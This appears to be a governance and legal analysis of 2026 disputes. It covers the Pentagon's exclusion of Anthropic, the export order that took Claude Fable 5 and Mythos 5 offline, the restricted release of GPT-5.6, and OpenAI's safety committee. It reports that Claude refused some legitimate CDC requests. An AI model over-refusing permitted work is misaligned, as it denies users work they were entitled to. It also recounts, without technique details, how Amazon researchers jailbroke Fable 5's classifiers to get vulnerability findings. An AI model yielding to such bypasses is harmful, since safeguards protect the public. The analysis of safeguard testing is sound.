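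The decision was large enough to go to the board. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The directors had time to meet within the three days and decide whether to accept the condition, offer a substitute or refuse. If the trustees disagreed, they could have done little in that time, since their main power is to choose directors. Any choice by the board would have been lawful, and because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the directors could have cited the safety of civilians and the privacy of Americans as reasons in their own right.

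### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had called Michael on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. Within about a day they had a rough framework. Altman settled the last details by phone at ten on Friday night, while Anthropic's lawyers were drafting a lawsuit, and then announced the deal on X.

OpenAI accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes", the condition Anthropic had refused. In exchange, it negotiated the right to build in technical guardrails based on its own safety principles. Earlier in the week, Altman had said publicly that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons. The company claimed to have kept to this because it would supply its models only through the cloud, and autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device. According to The Decoder,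 Anthropic had considered and dismissed this arrangement.

Anthropic therefore relied on a written prohibition that it had no technical means of enforcing. OpenAI gave up any general right to forbid a lawful use and relied on how it built and delivered the system. A technical limit works even if the customer ignores the contract, but it is weaker when it blocks something lawful that the Pentagon wants. Altman said that OpenAI did not want to weigh in on specific lawful military actions, which suggests that the company would have trouble defending the limit in such a case.

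Shoker also criticised OpenAI's promise that its technology would not "direct" autonomous weapons. A model could identify and rank targets without making the final decision, and OpenAI could say that it had not directed anything. Amodei was harsher, and in an internal memo that The Information published, he called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, which is a reason to discount his judgement somewhat, but the objection to the cloud argument is sound regardless of his motives.

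### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon used two statutes to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court on 9 March. The wording of the statutes explains much of the disagreement between the judges.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
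| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Set aside the designation, 27 August | Upheld the designation 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

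#### The California ruling

Lin's final ruling depended partly on the meaning of "adversary". Congress passed section 3252 after hearing that global supply chains exposed military systems to attack, and she read it as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic, by contrast, had argued openly about the terms of a contract. She reasoned that if stubbornness in a negotiation could make a supplier an adversary, the statute would place no real limit on the secretary.

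The department's technical case also narrowed during the lawsuit. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the military had deployed it, and that the department and its cloud providers tested every new model before use. The government offered no contrary evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many IT suppliers could do that, so Anthropic differed only in that the department distrusted it.

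The department had also failed to follow the required process. The statute required Hegseth to decide that less intrusive measures were unavailable and to explain to Congress which ones he had considered, but his letters to six congressional committees discussed none. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time.

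Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo among the reasons the risk had grown. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She set aside the designation but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

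#### The Washington ruling

Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that the whole definition required a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. The National Law Review explains that the majority took "manipulate" in its ordinary sense, which does not always imply bad intent. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks has manipulated the model's design and operation.

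Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent behaviour it does not want. He wrote that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would use the same ability to block military work that the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". In their view, the statute depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

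The majority also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One such case looks less alarming in Lin's order. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Still, the case shows that a safeguard for the general public can unintentionally obstruct legitimate government work.

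The majority accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" and not examine each use of Claude separately. They held that, given the need for speed, a chance to contest the exclusion afterwards was sufficiently fair. They also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI safety. The department had worked with the company through years of that advocacy.

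Both courts could be right about the designations, because only one of the two statutes requires an adversary. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. The findings on retaliation are much harder to reconcile, because both courts examined the same few weeks. The timing doesn't settle whether the penalties were retaliation, since Amodei refused the contract and criticised the government publicly in a single statement on 26 February. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's reading, because he had offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted the clause. Lin better explains the breadth of the penalties, because a dispute over one contract term does not account for a ban on unrelated private business, which the government conceded no statute authorised.

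#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. She applied a familiar rule of interpretation, under which a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. On her reading, "otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She also pointed to the law's history, which concerned hostile states rather than contractors that openly enforce their terms.

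She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced, even in good faith, a lawful restriction the government disliked. According to the National Law Review, ordinary companies could now count as supply-chain risks, such as an online software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying or an app developer that can send out updates that change how a program works.

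The majority's reading has support in the text, since Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute had "an adversary". But a definition that covers nearly every software supplier does little to identify the risky ones. In practice, the decision depends on whom the secretary chooses to designate, and the majority accepted that. Katsas wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

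### The June memo and the request for a rehearing

While both cases were pending, Trump issued a memo in June that required military suppliers generally to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The memo addresses the fear of an interruption during an operation much more directly than a designation does, because it restricts that conduct without removing the supplier.

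It could also delay safety work. Suppose a developer finds a new jailbreak (a way to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block) in a model the military already uses. Because a fix modifies the model, the rule, read literally, would require the developer to get approval before installing it. Officials might reasonably refuse if the fix also made the model reject legitimate requests. A developer that has promised to repair such flaws quickly should therefore make an exception for military versions or agree on an emergency procedure with the customer in advance.

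Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, preferably with all its active judges sitting. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. The government's argument is hard to accept, given how many suppliers the ruling could affect.

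The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few such requests.

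By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers to replace Claude, and its technology chief expected to finish that month. The exclusion covers only the department and its contractors' work for it. Other federal agencies had taken an interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to deploy Mythos only weeks after the designation. Lin saw this as further evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its systems.

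A victory at the rehearing would therefore come too late to recover most of the original work. It would matter more for Anthropic's business with other military suppliers, some of which may drop Claude altogether because they can't easily separate their Pentagon projects from the rest of their work.

### Safeguards as grounds for exclusion

For other developers, the most important part of the D.C. Circuit's ruling is that a safeguard can itself be the legal ground for excluding a product. Under the majority's reading, training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts as manipulation, so a board's decision to train a model this way carries legal risk apart from the terms of any contract. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so all of them could meet that part of the definition.

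For example, a developer might promise the public that its model won't explain how to make nerve agents, and train it to refuse. The model would then refuse questions from a military laboratory that has a legitimate need for the information to design protective equipment. If the two can't agree on a version for the laboratory, an official could argue that the developer has designed the product to deny the government a function it needs. The official would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would work, but the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to the department on both points.

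Putting the safeguard in the contract instead of the model would not remove the risk. Anthropic's two exclusions were contractual, and the majority still thought the department could fear that the company would enforce its views through training. OpenAI's approach carries a different risk, because technical guardrails fit the majority's description of manipulation more closely than a usage policy does. OpenAI's main protection is that the Pentagon agreed to the guardrails, and a later secretary might see them differently.

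Directors can reduce the risk without giving up the safeguard. Before selling to a military customer, they should have management list what the model will refuse, let the customer test it, and write the agreed refusals into the contract. They should also settle who can grant an exception and how fast, so that nobody has to negotiate one during an operation. If the customer needs a version with fewer safeguards, the board should be the one to approve it, as a change to the company's commitments, because building that version changes those commitments even if engineers do it without telling the board.

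The directors should also find out in advance how much revenue depends on companies that sell to the military. Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million agreement, but the possible loss of other customers was a larger danger. Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to drop it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of being associated with it. Lin's injunction limited the immediate damage within a month. A smaller developer that lost its early court case, as Anthropic did in Washington, might have to accept the government's terms before a final ruling.

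## The order against Fable 5 and the request over GPT-5.6

The Pentagon had wanted fewer limits on Claude, but in June 2026 other parts of the government wanted more. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers officials had approved. Both companies thought their models were ready for a wider release. Waiting would not obviously have broken either company's safety commitments, so the dispute was mostly about who decides when a model is safe enough.

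### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with classifiers that redirect requests about hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

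The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test these safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company claimed in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials did not object.

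Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was also a Glasswing partner. The trouble started when its researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past the safeguards and made the model point out weaknesses in software. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to the reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

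Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 pm, Washington time, in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 pm both models were offline.

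That afternoon, a request became a binding order. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. He gave no reason for the restrictions.

### How the order worked

Export controls let a government restrict the sale of goods and technology that could help an adversary. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most of them, usually through public lists of controlled items. The bureau can also notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

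Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or making it available to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Under export law, giving controlled technology to such a person inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give access to a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office, just as it did for a customer in Toronto.

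Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied by disabling both models for everyone and kept its older ones available. In a statement that night, it disagreed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and argued that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry.

The order also hindered some safety work. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign nationals could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that security teams in allied countries lost a tool for defending their networks. An order that demands more caution with a model can still leave people less safe if most of those with access to it were defenders, as with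 Mythos 5.

### Is access to a model an export?

Officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to a particular frontier model, and lawyers soon disputed whether they legally could. It isn't obvious that Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad types a question into Claude and reads the reply.

The rules on deemed exports apply to a "release" of technology or source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. The closest equivalent in AI is a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Fable 5's customers received only the model's answers, not its weights, because it ran on servers that Anthropic controlled.

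The bureau had long treated this kind of remote use as outside its rules. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

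The government will probably reply that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access may therefore eventually transfer much of what the model can do. Anthropic has itself accused foreign labs such as DeepSeek of distillation, so this argument is awkward for the company. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for a model when it doesn't matter for ordinary software.

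Rozenshtein offers another argument the government could make. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. The user clearly receives the answer, so the government would not have to argue that access is a release. However, Lutnick's letter covered the two models as a whole, and he did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. To justify a ban on all foreign use on this basis, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters failed to stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

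Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and both fit the order poorly. The first permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four House members, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether the department had completed the interagency review and given the public notice that the same section of the law requires. The second provision covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order applied it to every foreign person in the world, so a hospital in Norway was treated the same way as a Russian spy agency. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using the provision so broadly, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about military intelligence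 use.

Rozenshtein thought the legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing before Bloomberg published the text of the letter. After it was published, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view is more convincing as applied to ordinary users' access, but the department would have a good case if it ever restricted access to the model's weights.

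No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case once the models returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. A company in Anthropic's position has little reason to litigate if it can negotiate an end to the order within weeks, even when its legal arguments are good. As a result, the department can use the same tool again without a ruling that defines its limits.

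### What the jailbreak showed

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" had found a jailbreak that got past the barrier between Fable 5 and the full abilities of Mythos, and that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote. He said the government had then acted reluctantly, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

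Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak technique, which had been used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak.

The two sides agree that Anthropic declined to take the models down when officials asked. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Sacks's claim that Amodei also refused to fix the problem is less fair if Anthropic's account of the 90-minute deadline is right. Nobody could reliably train and test a new classifier in that time, so only withdrawal would have satisfied the government. Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 for a few days while it investigated, and a source familiar with the government's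 thinking told Axios that this would have prevented the order.

The evidence on how serious the finding was mostly favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the company's own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that network defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

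The most striking support came from the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and found both versions extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's specialists thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate. The evidence would be better if the centre had published the finding itself.

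Anthropic's first statement was also a little too reassuring. On 12 June the company described the technique only as a way to find known weaknesses, and it did not acknowledge the exploit code until 18 days later. Weaker models could write the same code, so the omission may not matter much technically. But officials had to decide within a day whether to trust the company's assessment, and the incomplete description gave them less reason to.

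The government also had a better argument than the one about these particular flaws. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. By this reasoning, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could match what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5. Officials needed to know whether someone who had slightly bypassed the safeguards could go on to bypass them completely and gain Mythos's capabilities through a public product.

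Anthropic answered that it had designed the classifiers to fail safely. They deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets into this margin without reaching the dangerous abilities beyond it, and Anthropic put the Amazon technique in this category. The company most fears a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole range of harmful behaviour. By 30 June nobody had found one for Fable 5, though Anthropic admits that somebody probably will eventually. Still, one minor success after thousands of hours of testing was weak evidence that a universal jailbreak was close.

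Officials may have had other reasons for acting. In the spring the administration approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that the list had grown by about 50, and one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that this damaged trust and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported a separate suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) recounts that Anthropic told Semafor the White House had not mentioned this in their talks about the jailbreak.

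Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, though Pete Hegseth welcomed it as proof that he had been right to expel the company. No public evidence shows that revenge was the motive. But if the government's real concern was who had access to Mythos, the jailbreak was partly an opportunity to issue the order, and Anthropic could not have ended the dispute by fixing the jailbreak on the first afternoon.

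### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but these had stalled two days later. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no company can currently build.

The negotiations improved after Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that Amodei took a "hands-off role" to reduce friction. Lutnick addressed his first letter to Amodei and the next two to Brown.

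In the second letter, on 26 June, he lifted Mythos 5's licence requirement for an approved list of more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), reserved the right to change the list at any time. Bringing Mythos 5 back first was odd if the jailbreak was the main concern, since it has fewer safeguards to bypass. The decision makes more sense if officials cared mostly about who the users were.

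Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which made the product somewhat less useful.

Lutnick's third letter listed three commitments by Anthropic, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out:

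- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to inform the government of malicious activity

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He did not define the circumstances or promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

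In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic said it would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its engineers would work alongside the testers. It would also tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for testing. Anthropic also promised to provide computing power and staff for joint research, and to work on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

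Anthropic has also begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each jailbreak would be scored on four criteria: how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same things and the technique unlocked only routine defensive work. It might score high for ease, because Anthropic described the technique as relatively simple. The proposal leaves open how much weight each criterion should have, so the company and the government could agree on all four scores and still disagree about whether to pull a model.

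### What Anthropic conceded and what it kept

The new classifier was a real concession. Anthropic agreed to block the behaviour Amazon had found, despite having argued that it was harmless and despite some inconvenience to customers. Keeping the model offline would have been worse, so Anthropic could reasonably agree to the classifier even if it still believed its own argument.

Early access and notification are larger concessions, but not entirely new. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and officials had helped to test Fable 5 itself. But Anthropic now has a stated obligation covering future models, and the secretary can now switch off its products if he decides that the company has not met it. The promises are still not law, but breaking one could bring back a legal restriction. Anthropic's directors therefore have a stronger reason to check that the company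 keeps these promises than to check that it follows most of the scaling policy, which the board can amend.

The vague terms favour the government. Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak on a Monday, decides that it is minor, and tells officials on Thursday in a routine report. This would probably be consistent with its announcement, in which it promised quick notice only of significant jailbreaks. But an official who thought the jailbreak was serious could say that the company had failed to report malicious activity or had been slow to address a security risk. There is no published rule for deciding who is right, and Lutnick or a successor could act before discussing it.

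Anthropic kept several things it cared about. It did not accept that the jailbreak was serious, and still described the finding as routine defensive work. It returned Fable 5 to the global market with its basic design unchanged. In its published commitments, the company offers testing before release but does not give officials a veto. It also promises to start repairs immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but does not promise to withdraw a model because an official asks, which was the government's original demand. It continued to argue that any power to block releases should come from a law with clear procedures.

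Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed, so Anthropic may have conceded more in private. From what is public, the company gave up some control over timing and information but kept the formal decision to release. How much control that decision gives Anthropic depends on whether the government is willing to use the same order again. Bove observes that Anthropic was then preparing to list its shares, and that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the listing.

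### The request over GPT-5.6

OpenAI involved the government earlier. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one and limit the first group to about 20.

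Quartz (2026) reported that the request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. Altman told employees in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer". OpenAI used softer words in public when the preview began on 26 June, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. A reader could easily miss that officials were deciding who got the model.

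OpenAI cited a government request, not a law. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The closest thing to a legal basis was President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. OpenAI had already given officials about a month with GPT-5.6, roughly the period planned under the framework, which was not yet ready. Having the government choose a private company's customers goes well beyond the early access described in the order.

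OpenAI was nevertheless under considerable pressure. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic 12 days earlier, and Fable 5 was still offline. The Decoder adds that Lutnick phoned Altman even after OpenAI had told senior officials about its plans for a limited release. Lutnick would hardly have needed to make a threat. A person familiar with the Fable 5 case had already called it a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted to Axios that companies would not risk crossing the White House.

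Altman agreed to the limits but objected to them publicly. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who could use them. It described the preview as a short-term step towards a broader release and a repeatable process for later models. On 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public.

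OpenAI probably did better commercially, because its customers had to wait for a new product, while Anthropic's customers lost one that some had already built into their businesses. But a request gives outsiders much less to examine than an order does. Lutnick's letter named its legal grounds, so lawyers could dispute them, members of Congress could ask about them and a customer could sue. A business that officials left off the GPT-5.6 list could not easily challenge its exclusion, because OpenAI had made the formal decision and could lawfully choose its own customers.

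For the same reason, OpenAI's directors had more freedom than Anthropic's. The business judgment rule would have protected them whether they agreed or refused. They could have offered a substitute, such as a public release with the riskiest cybersecurity functions switched off. They could also have asked for written criteria and an end date before agreeing. Refusing outright would have been risky, since the Commerce Department had just shown how quickly it could turn a request into an order. A short delay with a public objection was defensible, and it would have been easier to defend if OpenAI had said plainly that officials were approving each customer.

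### Who made the decisions

Executives handled both cases in public. At Anthropic, Amodei and other officials argued with the administration on 12 June, and Brown later negotiated the return of the models. The reconstructions of the shutdown by Axios and by Herrera and Nolan do not mention a decision by the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, Altman met White House officials, spoke with Lutnick and explained the limits to employees. It is unclear from those dealings whether he first took the request to the board or its Safety and Security Committee.

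Once Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic's directors had little to decide, because they could not lawfully let the company ignore it. The real choice came in the 90 minutes before the government's first deadline. Few boards could meet, read a technical report and weigh a pause against the harm to customers in that time, but a board can decide in advance who may take a model offline in an emergency and what evidence would justify it. For instance, it could authorise two named executives to pause a model for up to 72 hours whenever a government agency or a major partner reports a serious bypass, and require them to brief the directors the same day. If Anthropic had used such a rule on 11 June, it might have lost three days of sales instead of 18.

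The settlement was different because Anthropic had more than two weeks to negotiate it and the promises cover models the company has not yet built. Brown was not a director that autumn. A promise about future releases that the government can enforce with a shutdown is important enough that the full board should approve it and the trustees should hear about it before the company makes it. OpenAI's directors had at least a day or two, and probably longer, between Altman's conversation with Lutnick and the launch to ask how long the approvals would last and what the company would do if officials wanted them to continue.

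## OpenAI's safety committee and the terms set by two attorneys general

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model that management wants to release. The nonprofit's board gave the committee its powers in September 2024. A year later, two state attorneys general made OpenAI promise to preserve those powers, so OpenAI can't remove them as easily as Anthropic can amend its scaling policy.

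### The states' leverage

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors and capped their profits. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, investors put in another $6.6 billion in late 2024, on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. OpenAI's first plan to restructure would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business.

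A charity holds its assets for the public, and state officials protect the public's interest in them, whereas stockholders can usually agree among themselves to reorganise a company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on a state law that makes him responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. That law also covers nonprofits incorporated elsewhere that do business in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

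Either attorney general could have asked a court to block the restructuring. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI won might have delayed the deal long enough to endanger the investors' money, which probably explains why the company negotiated for so long. In April 2025, ten former employees urged both officials to stop the conversion, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. Later that year, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control and instead proposed a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit.

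Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the memorandum on 27 October 2025. The next day Jennings announced a "statement of no objection" with nearly the same terms, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and disputes over it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that a coalition of over 60 California nonprofits had argued that the state should force OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity. The attorneys general instead left the existing nonprofit in place, with about 26 percent of the company's value and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

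### The terms that govern safety decisions

Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The nonprofit and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out, so outsiders don't know exactly which actions need approval.

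The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was chair at the time of the restructuring and still held the post in September 2026. He may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information directors regularly receive, plus any they get on safety.

OpenAI's directors also work under a stricter rule than the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. On safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission. If a dangerous flaw in a model would take two months to fix and the delay would cost the company billions in sales, an ordinary public benefit board could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI's directors may not consider the stockholders' loss.

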